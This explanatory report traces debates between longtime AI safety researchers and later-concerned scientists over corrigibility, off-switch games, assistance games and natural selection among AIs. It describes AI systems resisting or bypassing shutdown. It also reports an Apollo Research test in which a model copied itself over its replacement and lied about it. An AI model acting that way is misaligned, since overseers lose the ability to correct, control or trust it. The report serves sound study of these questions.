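# How longtime AI safety researchers answered the scientists who became concerned later, 2014 to 2026

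## The two groups and the terms of their disagreement

AI safety researchers study, among other things, the possibility that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. Until about 2014, most work on that possibility came from a handful of small nonprofits and from people debating it online. Then some of the most eminent scientists in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, began to publicly give the same warning: Stuart Russell in 2014, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in 2023. They also proposed remedies. The people who had worked on the problem for years welcomed these scientists but criticized their remedies. This report calls the earlier group the veterans and the later group the newly concerned scientists.

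### The veterans

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to its own history, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky, who had no university training in the subject, decided that getting such a machine to share human values would be a serious problem in itself, and the institute began working on it. It took its current name in 2013 and spent the next five years mostly on foundational mathematics. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their research, or anyone's, would succeed in time. MIRI now spends much of its effort telling the public that AI development should stop. Its president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky.

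Much of the veterans' writing appeared on two websites. Yudkowsky started blogging about rationality in 2006 on a site run by the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 those posts became the starting material for LessWrong, a forum on human reasoning where AI was at first one topic among many. The team that rebuilt LessWrong later added the Alignment Forum, a more selective site for technical work. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) marked its public opening after two months of testing.

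Many veterans never worked at MIRI. Paul Christiano is the most important of them here, because he shares many of Yudkowsky's worries but little of his certainty. Introducing him on a podcast, Filan (2021) said that he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, went to OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center. Others worked at DeepMind, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (closed in 2024), at the funder Open Philanthropy, or at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Russell founded the Berkeley center, so the two groups overlapped from early on.

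### The newly concerned scientists

Russell is a computer science professor at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook. He took up the issue publicly on 1 May 2014, when he, the physicist Stephen Hawking and colleagues warned against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction in *Stephen Hawking*, an article for The Independent. They wrote that little serious research on the question was being done outside four institutes, one of which was MIRI. Two years later Russell won a grant of over $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for his center, according to a Future of Life Institute profile of him, and in 2019 he published the book *Human Compatible*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who came out of the LessWrong community, wrote in his *Book Review* (2020) that the book mattered partly because, whatever its contents, it proved that a top scientist thought AI safety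 worth a book. The earlier book that served this purpose, *Superintelligence* (2014), was by a philosopher, Nick Bostrom.

Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, went public with his concerns in May 2023 when he left Google. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun and founded the Mila institute in Montreal, did the same that spring. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio recalled that he had read books on AI safety and talked to people about it without taking it seriously, until ChatGPT appeared and he began to think about whether his children and grandchild would have a life in 10 or 20 years. He wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but by mid-2023 had cut that estimate to 5 to 20 years.

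Dan Hendrycks does not belong with these men, though he is sometimes grouped with them. He trained in machine learning at Berkeley, and safety was already a main theme of his research when he finished his doctorate in 2022. He runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. His 2023 paper on natural selection drew some of the sharpest criticism, and the veterans who attacked it were criticizing another kind of safety researcher.

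### Alignment, agents and instrumental goals

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Most of the difficulty is in those unforeseen situations. An agent is a system designed or trained to produce whatever outputs will bring about particular outcomes in the world. A chess program is an agent, though only on the board, while a thermometer is not.

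Suppose a company gives a software assistant one task, to finish translating a long report by midnight, and the office manager starts shutting down the computers at ten. The assistant can't translate while switched off, so actions that keep it running score better than actions that don't. If it is an agent, and good at working out what its outputs lead to, it has a reason to message the manager asking for its machine to stay on. It has just as much reason to copy itself to another server, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Russell's version of this argument, in a summary by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Staying on is an instrumental goal, a subgoal that helps with almost any final goal. Getting money and computing power are also instrumental goals.

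This argument shows that the assistant has an incentive to prevent its shutdown, but not that it will act on it. The assistant might not foresee the shutdown, or its training might have penalized interference heavily enough to outweigh leaving one report unfinished. There is some experimental evidence, however, from a test that Bengio described by Apollo Research, a group that examines models for deception. A model read in its files that a new version would replace it. It planned how to avoid this, copied itself over the new version, and, when asked what had happened, gave an answer that Bengio calls a blatant lie. He takes this as a sign of a self-preservation goal that no one requested. He also offers a more ordinary explanation for some such behavior: models learn by completing text that humans wrote, and humans mostly want to stay alive. A model imitating a person who wants to live could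 produce much the same transcript as one that has calculated how shutdown would affect its task, but the two would need different fixes.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Wrong specification occurs when the makers of a system ask for the wrong thing. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) explains why this turns out so badly. If a system controls *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values, because it will accept any change in them for the slightest gain in the objective. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Suppose the translation assistant controls how fast it finishes and how much company money it spends on rented computers, but its objective counts only speed. If every extra thousand dollars saves one second, the best plan under that objective is to spend the whole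 account.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio considers the obvious fix of listing things the system must not do. He describes a system with a main goal G and a safety specification S written in ordinary language. If the system can easily reach G while respecting every reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it will look for readings of S that let it reach G by following the wording but defeating the purpose, much as a firm's lawyers look for loopholes in a statute. Legislatures close such loopholes one at a time, after the damage is done. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do the same with a system smarter than the lawyers.

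A system can also learn the wrong goal through wrong generalization, even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, bilingual experts might grade ten thousand practice translations correctly, and the accurate translation might always be the one they approve. A system aimed at accuracy and a system aimed at approval would then earn identical marks, so training could not favor either. The difference would appear later, when the system translates from a language that no one in the office can read. Christiano goes further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a long reply to Yudkowsky. He argues that past some level of capability, a very wide range of motivations would lead a system to perform well in training, because performing well preserves its influence for later.

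Fixing one of these faults does not necessarily fix the other. Even a perfect written statement of what people want would not guarantee that a neural network had learned it from its examples. Russell's 2014 argument concerns only specification, while Bengio's 2024 essay also addresses learning. Bengio writes that engineers design the learning process, which then determines the system's behavior, and that the result is so complex and opaque that they have trouble ruling out hidden intentions.

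### Where they divided

Both groups held that a sufficiently capable agent with the wrong goal could be fatal to humanity, a point on which AI researchers at large agree much less. They disagreed on three questions.

MIRI holds that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment, and that the default outcome is human extinction. Bengio sounded similar in 2023, when he wrote that more than a decade of work on alignment had produced little to reassure him. But he described the reliable control of AI goals as an open research problem, which implies that it should be funded and staffed, whereas MIRI's leaders had given up on the field's existing research directions three years earlier.

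Bengio has thought since at least 2023 that a system that isn't an agent would avoid the problem. In an FAQ that year, he wrote that he was "quite confident" that people could build superhuman oracles, systems that only answer questions, and that these would be safe because they would have no goals and no self to preserve. But he conceded in the same answer that anyone could turn an oracle into an agent by writing a small program that asks it how to reach some goal and then acts on the replies, as the hobbyist project Auto-GPT had just done with ChatGPT. Veterans had been arguing over such "tool AI" for years by then, and many doubted that a strong enough predictor would stay free of goals.

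Bengio separates the problem of controlling an advanced AI from what he calls the coordination problem, the politics of who builds it and under what restraints. He argues that if humanity solved coordination perfectly, it could do without alignment, since everyone could refrain from risky experiments. In practice he has asked for licensing, audits, treaties "with real teeth" and an international body to develop the most powerful systems. The veterans do not oppose regulation as a group. MIRI wants a complete halt until someone solves alignment, which is stricter than anything in Bengio's FAQ. The two sides disagree about whether milder measures accomplish much and whether governments can manage the strict ones. Christiano thinks that not building powerful AI would require a kind of geopolitical coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear.

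### The veterans among themselves

Longtime safety researchers differed widely in their estimates of the risk. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He reported the answers in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent. Among the replies that Bensinger quoted, the lowest was 2 percent and the highest was 96. The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80 percent, while those who named another organization averaged about 28.

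Bensinger had overestimated how much his colleagues agreed. In 2017 he guessed that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five leading groups would put the chance of a permanent, drastic loss from unsolved technical safety problems above 10 percent. On a nearly equivalent question in the survey, 11 of 19 respondents did. The response rate was 38 percent, so the survey can't establish the field's average opinion, but it is enough to show that the field had no consensus. There was still none in February 2026, when 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk answered a similar question. Their estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

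Yudkowsky is at the top of the range; he told a reporter that the chance of AI killing him was 99.5 percent. Christiano in 2023 put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and asked readers to treat the number as having half a significant figure. His reply to Yudkowsky opens with 19 points of agreement, among them that AI systems have a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity and that no current plan for aligning them is likely to work without much revision. He then objects to Yudkowsky's confidence, arguing that society has put very little effort into alignment, so "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is," and MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) is little evidence about whether others could. He adds that Yudkowsky has a poor record at predicting how science goes, having bet against the existence of the Higgs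 boson. That is a fair reason to doubt Yudkowsky's authority on how research proceeds, but it doesn't weaken his arguments about AI.

Yudkowsky dislikes the practice of exchanging probabilities of doom. In a thread reproduced as *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025), he compares it to the party game of swapping made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI. He would rather ask people for "the minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. This is a good question, partly because two people who both say 30 percent may want entirely different policies.

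### What a forum thread can show

Much of the veterans' criticism exists only as posts and comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Their writers speak only for themselves and sometimes use pseudonyms. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a question-and-answer page about the site, says 50 to 100 members can post there without review. Everyone else can submit a piece for review or post it on LessWrong, where a member or an administrator may promote it to the Forum. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify for membership, so a comment from a non-member may well come from an expert, though it could come from anyone. The commenters on that page include a beginner who explains why the recommended reading list confused him and a user named AI_Symbiote who hopes to integrate AI into human consciousness through neural interfaces.

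The forum's founders hoped that voting would work somewhat like peer review. Votes do push careless work down the page, but they reflect what readers liked, and no editor requires an author to answer a good objection. Commenters are probably also unrepresentative of readers. Bensinger noticed that the people in his survey who gave high probabilities of disaster left far more comments than the rest, and he couldn't explain why. If the same is true on the forums, the comments under one of Bengio's proposals will be more pessimistic than its readers are overall. The comments also won't include the views of people who thought the proposal reasonable and said nothing, or who never opened it.

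## Stuart Russell's deferential machines and MIRI's objection, 2014 to 2019

In the five years after his King Midas article, Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley developed a proposal for avoiding badly written objectives by leaving the objective unspecified. A machine's goal would be to satisfy human preferences, but it would start out unsure what they were and would have to learn them from people. Russell argued that such a machine would accept correction, even shutdown, because a person reaching for the off switch would be evidence that it had misunderstood what people wanted. MIRI replied that this would work only while the machine still had something to learn about those preferences.

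Russell's *Human Compatible* states the proposal as three principles, listed in *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Two Turing Award winners endorsed the book, one of whom had come to share Russell's concerns, according to *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a LessWrong post by someone who had spent two summers at Russell's center.

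A machine's uncertainty about its objective affects its behavior only if it treats what people do as evidence about that objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine with no way to learn more about its objective may as well replace its uncertainty with an average. If it thinks a job is worth either 10 or 20, with equal odds, and can never find out which, it will act as if the job were worth 15.

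### Assistance games

The same four researchers, including Russell, had defined the setting a few months earlier in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward a person is pursuing from how they act. One obvious flaw is that a robot that adopted the preferences of people it watched in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. Another is that the method assumes the person is acting alone, and someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher because they won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

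So the researchers modeled the problem as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and revises them as it watches the human act. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

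In their example, a human makes two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human very slightly prefers paperclips. Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that began by treating every θ as equally likely, and assumed the human was acting alone, would conclude only that θ is above 0.5. Its best guess would be 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore has a reason to teach the robot, and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the rules don't mention teaching or learning.

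This also means a robot learns less from people who aren't trying to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if a person acts as though alone, and their action is best under two different goals, the robot cannot become certain which goal they have, however reliable the person is.

### Why an uncertain machine would allow shutdown

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action with value *u* to the human, but it doesn't know *u*. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either permit the action or switch the robot off.

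A rational human permits the action when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(*u*, 0) in every case, and E[max(*u*, 0)] on average. Since max(*u*, 0) is never smaller than *u* and never smaller than 0, its average can't be smaller than either alternative:

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

The two sides are equal only if the robot is already sure that the action isn't harmful, or sure that it isn't helpful. Otherwise, the robot does strictly better by leaving the switch alone.

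Suppose the translation assistant has finished its report and could send it to the client immediately. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the manager would be glad, which is worth +40, and a 40 percent chance that the manager would want to cut something first, which is worth −60. Sending the report immediately has an expected value of 24 − 24 = 0. If the manager can veto it first, the bad outcome is worth 0 instead of −60, and the expected value rises to 24.

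If the assistant is instead 99 percent sure, sending at once is worth 39.0 and waiting is worth 39.6. The advantage of waiting has shrunk to 0.6, so if asking lowers the value by 1, by using up the manager's time or the client's patience, the assistant has no reason to ask. The manager's mistakes can also remove the reason to wait. If the manager is equally likely to err in either direction, an assistant that is 60 percent sure should wait for anyone who decides better than a coin toss, but one that is 99 percent sure should wait only for a manager who is wrong less than about 1.5 percent of the time.

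Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized this and proved that a robot certain of the human's preferences will defer only to a perfectly rational human. They thought some refusals were correct, for example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also considered making the robot permanently unsure of itself, but found that it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that the loss from excess doubt grows with the number of available actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which came out of a MIRIx workshop, extended the analysis to any pattern of belief and human error.

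### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot makes one decision, and its only source of information is the human's choice about whether to switch it off. In his objection, which he named the problem of fully updated deference, Yudkowsky considers a machine with more time and more ways to learn.

Suppose an AI has three theories of what people want. It acts on one, its programmers try to switch it off, and it concludes that this theory was wrong. The remaining two are equally likely. Acting on the right one would be worth 100 and acting on the wrong one nothing, so a guess is worth 50 on average. If the AI lets the programmers switch it off, they might achieve 60 without its help. Between these two options, Russell is right that the AI should allow the shutdown. But its best option is to block the switch, study people until it knows which theory is true, and then act on that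 theory, which is worth close to 100. An AI that can foresee this will resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

If one of the two remaining theories is correct, this may not be a disaster. The objection matters when the AI's way of learning can never reach the truth. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It is uncertain about human preferences and needs to consult people, so it asks them the color. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

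Making some of the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help. If nothing people do could settle the question, their reaching for the switch gives the AI no evidence about it, and the AI will act on the average, as in the case of the job worth 10 or 20. That average is a fixed objective, which the AI has the usual reason to protect.

The Berkeley researchers had conceded the main point in 2016. They wrote in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed, and then decide whether to act, and they left the problem to future work. Yudkowsky thought the problem was fatal to the whole approach, at least as a way of getting machines to allow shutdown.

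### Carey's sign error

The other objection from MIRI's side concerns programming mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a paper MIRI funded, gives the example of a machine whose code may contain one wrong sign. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, the programmers have typed a plus instead of the minus, so the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

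A machine with this fault takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. In 5 percent of cases, the fault coincides with θ = 1 and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No other part of the game can make up for that loss. Adding a shutdown button changes nothing, because the faulty machine still expects to gain by ignoring it. Learning more about people doesn't help either, because the machine can know θ perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion about what is valuable.

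Carey then tried three fixes. If the programmers hard-wire the machine to obey the shutdown command, the human can get an average of 0.9, but only until the machine finds a way to avoid the situations in which the button works. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but fails if avoiding the button would slightly increase it, for example because the machine can use the button's parts for something else.

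Carey concluded that the Berkeley theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button." He wanted a small separate module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would stop the machine even if they had got the rest of the system badly wrong. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within Russell's framework, so he was not calling for researchers to abandon that framework.

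In Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), one of the authors offers the natural defense that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and adds that Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors never believed they had solved the case Carey described. That is fair to them, but people need an off switch mainly when something else has gone wrong, and a guarantee that holds only if the programmers have made no serious mistake doesn't cover those cases.

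### Russell's reply

Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in 2022 through comments on Alexander's post. Russell thought the paperclip example was rigged, because it could happen only if the designers had given zero probability to every human preference except paperclips in various colors. In his view, a sensible machine would start with a weak prior, spreading its initial probabilities widely, and would narrow them gradually while acting cautiously and asking permission. Even if it settled on preferences that were 0.1 percent off, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve by themselves. He also saw no problem with the machine declining a shutdown if it did so only to keep observing and this was guaranteed to be harmless.

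Yudkowsky answered that the machine would stop looking for evidence once it expected that more evidence wouldn't be worth gathering, which could happen long before it was certain. He thought that with any learning rule anyone knew how to state, the machine would by then have settled far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that nobody needed to switch off, but its designers still wouldn't be able to switch it off, and if they had left out a line of code, they couldn't add it later.

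Yudkowsky seems to be right about shutdown. The machine may do harm after further observation, even if the observation itself is harmless. Russell also assumes what is in dispute when he uses the 0.1 percent figure, since he measures the error by how much value people lose. A small mistake in what the machine learns could lead to an enormous loss, as in Russell's own King Midas argument.

A wide prior helps less than it appears to, because the machine also needs a correct theory of how behavior reveals preferences. In an example from Freedman and Gleave's post, a robot is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it decides that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes. It gave chocolate a fair chance at the start, but its theory of your behavior leads it to dismiss your protests. There may also be no right answer for it to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025)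 objects that assistance games are uncertain about which utility function a person has, when it is doubtful that people have one at all.

Russell's case is stronger on whether his approach is progress of another kind. Alexander had written that learning preferences only moves the problem up a level, because someone must still write correct rules for learning them. Russell replied that by this standard a square-root algorithm is no advance on guessing square roots. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. His claim that every rule then available would end in catastrophe was a prediction about machines no one had built, and he did not prove it in the exchange.

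### What later work changed

Alexander also complained that nobody knew how to make a modern neural network play an assistance game. Training rewards a network for good results, and there is no obvious place in the process to insert uncertainty about what people want. Russell answered that this was true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with more programmable methods. Researchers have since made some progress. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, the first method for solving assistance games at scale, which gave effective help in the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. This answers the claim that it can't be done at all, but it doesn't show that a trained network would have assistance as its goal in situations unlike its training, which is the problem of wrong generalization again.

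Later theoretical work has mostly made the 2016 result look narrower. Freedman and Gleave let the game run for 100 rounds. If the human rejects the first proposal and orders a shutdown, the robot stays on, because it can propose something better in the next round. Giving the human a third reply, "wait," restores obedience, because a person who chooses shutdown over waiting must really mean it. Freedman and Gleave also found that disobedient robots typically paused or asked again, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and doubt that anyone wants a household robot so deferential that it asks permission to pick up each mug.

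The most awkward result comes from a paper Russell co-wrote, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which considers an assistant that knows something the human doesn't. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system its code was written for. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, because it crashes the old system. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old, for an average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

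So an assistant with no wrong goals, working for a perfectly rational person, will sometimes bypass the off switch for that person's benefit. If it could tell the person everything it knew, it could always defer. But an AI more capable than people is likely to know things it can't easily convey, and in some cases giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less. To someone watching, an assistant that bypassed the off switch for this reason would look much like a machine that had learned the wrong goal.

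Some researchers now look for other ways to make machines defer. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks obedience and a working off switch above the machine's task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them, and proves a version of corrigibility that doesn't depend on uncertainty about preferences. This is closer to what Carey asked for. Researchers don't agree that it is enough, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still defends uncertainty as a requirement.

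### The Facebook debate of 2019

While MIRI argued with Russell about his proposed solution, much of his field doubted that there was a problem. In September 2019 LeCun, then at Facebook, posted an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, which argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. Russell, Bengio and others replied to the post, and Ben Pace copied the thread to LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

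Russell stated his coffee argument as a toy problem in which a person has some small chance of switching off the coffee-fetching robot, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best solution includes pressing the button. If the chance of interference is one in a thousand, pressing it raises the probability of coffee from 0.999 to 1. Zador objected that killing people is risky because they retaliate, so it would rarely be the best plan. Russell replied that Zador was denying that 2+2 equals 4 by changing one of the 2s. Both were right, because Russell's result assumes that pressing the button has no downside. If the downside outweighs the 0.001 gain in the probability of coffee, the robot should leave the person alone.

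LeCun mainly argued that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligent machine without safeguards in its objective. If something still went wrong, people could add new terms to the objective, as societies do with laws, or build a second machine to defeat the first. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as evidence that competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions, but LeCun's point was that they had noticed and changed it. LeCun said the remaining disagreement was whether anyone might inadvertently build a system with a bad objective that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify. The off-switch game was meant to answer that question. Russell wanted machines built on a different plan and was not asking people to stop building them, though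 in 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause.

Bengio spent much of the thread summarizing each side for the other. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the problem and Russell would not. Bengio himself thought it reasonable to expect a solution eventually, and said dangerous machines were "not for tomorrow." He was more worried that someone would use AI to gain power. But he liked Russell's use of uncertainty, particularly the idea that a machine should avoid actions that it estimates might hurt people. He took up this idea in 2024, using sets of hypotheses about harm.

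LessWrong readers mostly sided with Russell on the substance. One matched LeCun's five suggestions to existing lines of safety research, such as limiting an AI's tasks or confining it, and complained that each was much harder than LeCun made it sound. He was also, the reader said, discouraging people from doing the work. Another reader partly defended LeCun, arguing that he had been more successful than Russell in AI research this century, so his instincts about how research proceeds deserved weight, even if they might not carry over to safety. A reader who had spent that summer trying to prove when seeking power is optimal thought both sides were confused. He wrote that they should have been debating how probable power-seeking is, and he doubted that anyone had changed their mind.

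Bengio made the best impression. Pace praised him for "great facilitation." Another commenter, who considered Bengio firmly outside the LessWrong community, thought he had made good points throughout and moderated well. The commenter also thought that Russell, whose views were closer to the community's, had made barbed remarks that could have derailed the conversation.

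## The argument that natural selection favors AIs, and its reception

LeCun and Zador argued that humans want power and survival because their ancestors had to compete for both, and that intelligent machines, which have no such ancestors, would leave people alone. LeCun wrote that AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection," in a passage that the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in his essay *The Selfish Machine*. Dan Hendrycks disputed this premise in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (March 2023). He argued that competition between companies and between armies would subject AI systems to natural selection, and that selection would make the most influential of them selfish.

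In an appendix, Hendrycks also criticized the veterans' earlier accounts of AI risk for depending on flaws in training, and often on a single system in one laboratory that suddenly becomes all-powerful. He expected many systems that improve gradually. In that world, he wrote, Bostrom's well-known machine that turns everything into paperclips would lose to rivals without that single goal.

### From three conditions to selfish machines

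Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't require DNA, and Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Chrome spread because people preferred it, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

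AI systems meet all three conditions easily. Companies and armies want different things from them, so the systems vary. Developers base new systems on old ones, and even when training from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Customers adopt some systems and abandon others. But the conditions are so weak that, by Hendrycks's own account, musical genres, car designs and legal systems meet them too. He thinks AI systems are more dangerous because they can act for themselves and may eventually manage without people, so the argument depends mostly on which traits will spread.

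Hendrycks argues that natural selection favors AIs with selfish traits, in an unusually broad sense of the word. He calls behavior selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish, and so is a program that takes over a task and leaves a worker unemployed, even if the program has no concept of a human. He also counts apps that make it harder for users to limit their own use, and AIs that help people build more capable but less understandable AIs.

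In his main scenario, companies give AI agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, together with rules such as "don't break the law." A less scrupulous company changes the rule to "don't get caught breaking the law." Its agents have more options than the law-abiding ones, so they win whenever cheating helps and nobody notices. Managers check the agents' work carefully at first but stop after months without errors. Then they hand over bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because their competitors have done so. Competition puts even more pressure on armies. A government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but certain defeat without them, may rationally accept the risk.

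Selection can also favor self-preservation in systems that, unlike the translation assistant, don't plan. Hendrycks considers two systems, one easy to switch off and one so tied into a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. People will switch off the first kind more often, so after many rounds most of the surviving systems will be hard to remove.

Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, and cites the move from Deep Blue, the chess program whose rules IBM's engineers could inspect, to AlphaZero, which taught itself, and then to language models with abilities that their makers hadn't expected. These examples show that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more inclined to pursue their own interests, unless opacity itself counts as selfish.

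### Why kindness would not evolve, and what to do about it

Hendrycks considers whether the main biological explanations for why animals help one another would also make AIs kind to people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and a far more capable AI would have about as little reason to cooperate with people. Kin selection favors helping a relative when the helper's loss, divided by the relative's gain, is less than their degree of relatedness. (The paper states this inequality backwards, but nothing else in the argument depends on it.) AIs would be much more closely related to each other than to humans, so kin selection would lead them to favor one another over people. Selection between groups could have the same effect. Chimpanzees, for example, are loyal to their own troop and vicious to others.

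He also doubts that smarter machines would reason their way to morality. That would protect people only if moral truths existed, could be discovered and were good for humans, and if the machines acted on them. An AI that concluded it should maximize total pleasure might decide to replace humans with something that uses less space and energy.

The first of his three kinds of remedy is to design better motives. For example, an AI could simulate a parliament of moral theories with seats in proportion to their plausibility, perhaps 40 percent for utilitarians and 30 percent each for two rival schools, and follow their compromise. The second is to constrain actions from within, using an "artificial conscience" that screens out harmful actions the agent is considering. Making the system honest would be of limited help, because a system that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe would report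 nothing wrong.

Hendrycks's third remedy is institutions. Governments could regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, and cooperative AIs could band together against any AI that tried to seize power, much as human groups resist would-be tyrants. He admits that this alliance would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and that the result would be catastrophic if the alliance's members turned against people.

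In his conclusion, Hendrycks recommends funding safety research, withholding rights from AIs for several decades, and cooperating internationally to "extinguish competitive pressures." The cooperation matters most because if the market rewards unscrupulous agents, as he argues, a company that builds a conscience into its product will lose customers to one that doesn't, and the technical remedies will disappear along with the companies that adopted them. He has since proposed that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence.

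### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from evolution, but they compare it with the training of a single system. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of humans by one criterion, roughly how many copies of their genes they left behind, directly or through relatives. It produced hunger and sexual desire, which worked well enough by that criterion. Humans later became able to reason about reproduction, but they invented condoms instead of adopting it as their goal. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, which argues against Soares's version, restates it as a warning to engineers that the systems they train may generalize wrongly in the same way.

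The two arguments make nearly opposite predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a system will end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded, while Hendrycks fears that a population of systems will acquire exactly the traits that competition rewards.

Critics on the forums often missed the difference between Hendrycks's argument and the comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between evolution and training. *Evolution Solved Alignment* replies to Soares that evolution should be judged by reproductive success, and that humans, who number eight billion, have been very successful. That may weaken the comparison with training, but it doesn't weaken Hendrycks's argument, since it implies that selection works. Others objected that engineers control training far more closely than evolution controlled human brains, which is also an objection only to Yudkowsky and Soares. The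 forum post *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* reports that safety researchers dismiss evolution because any programmer would choose a better algorithm. They are right about the algorithm, but Hendrycks was describing which AI systems people keep, and never suggested that anyone use evolution to write the software.

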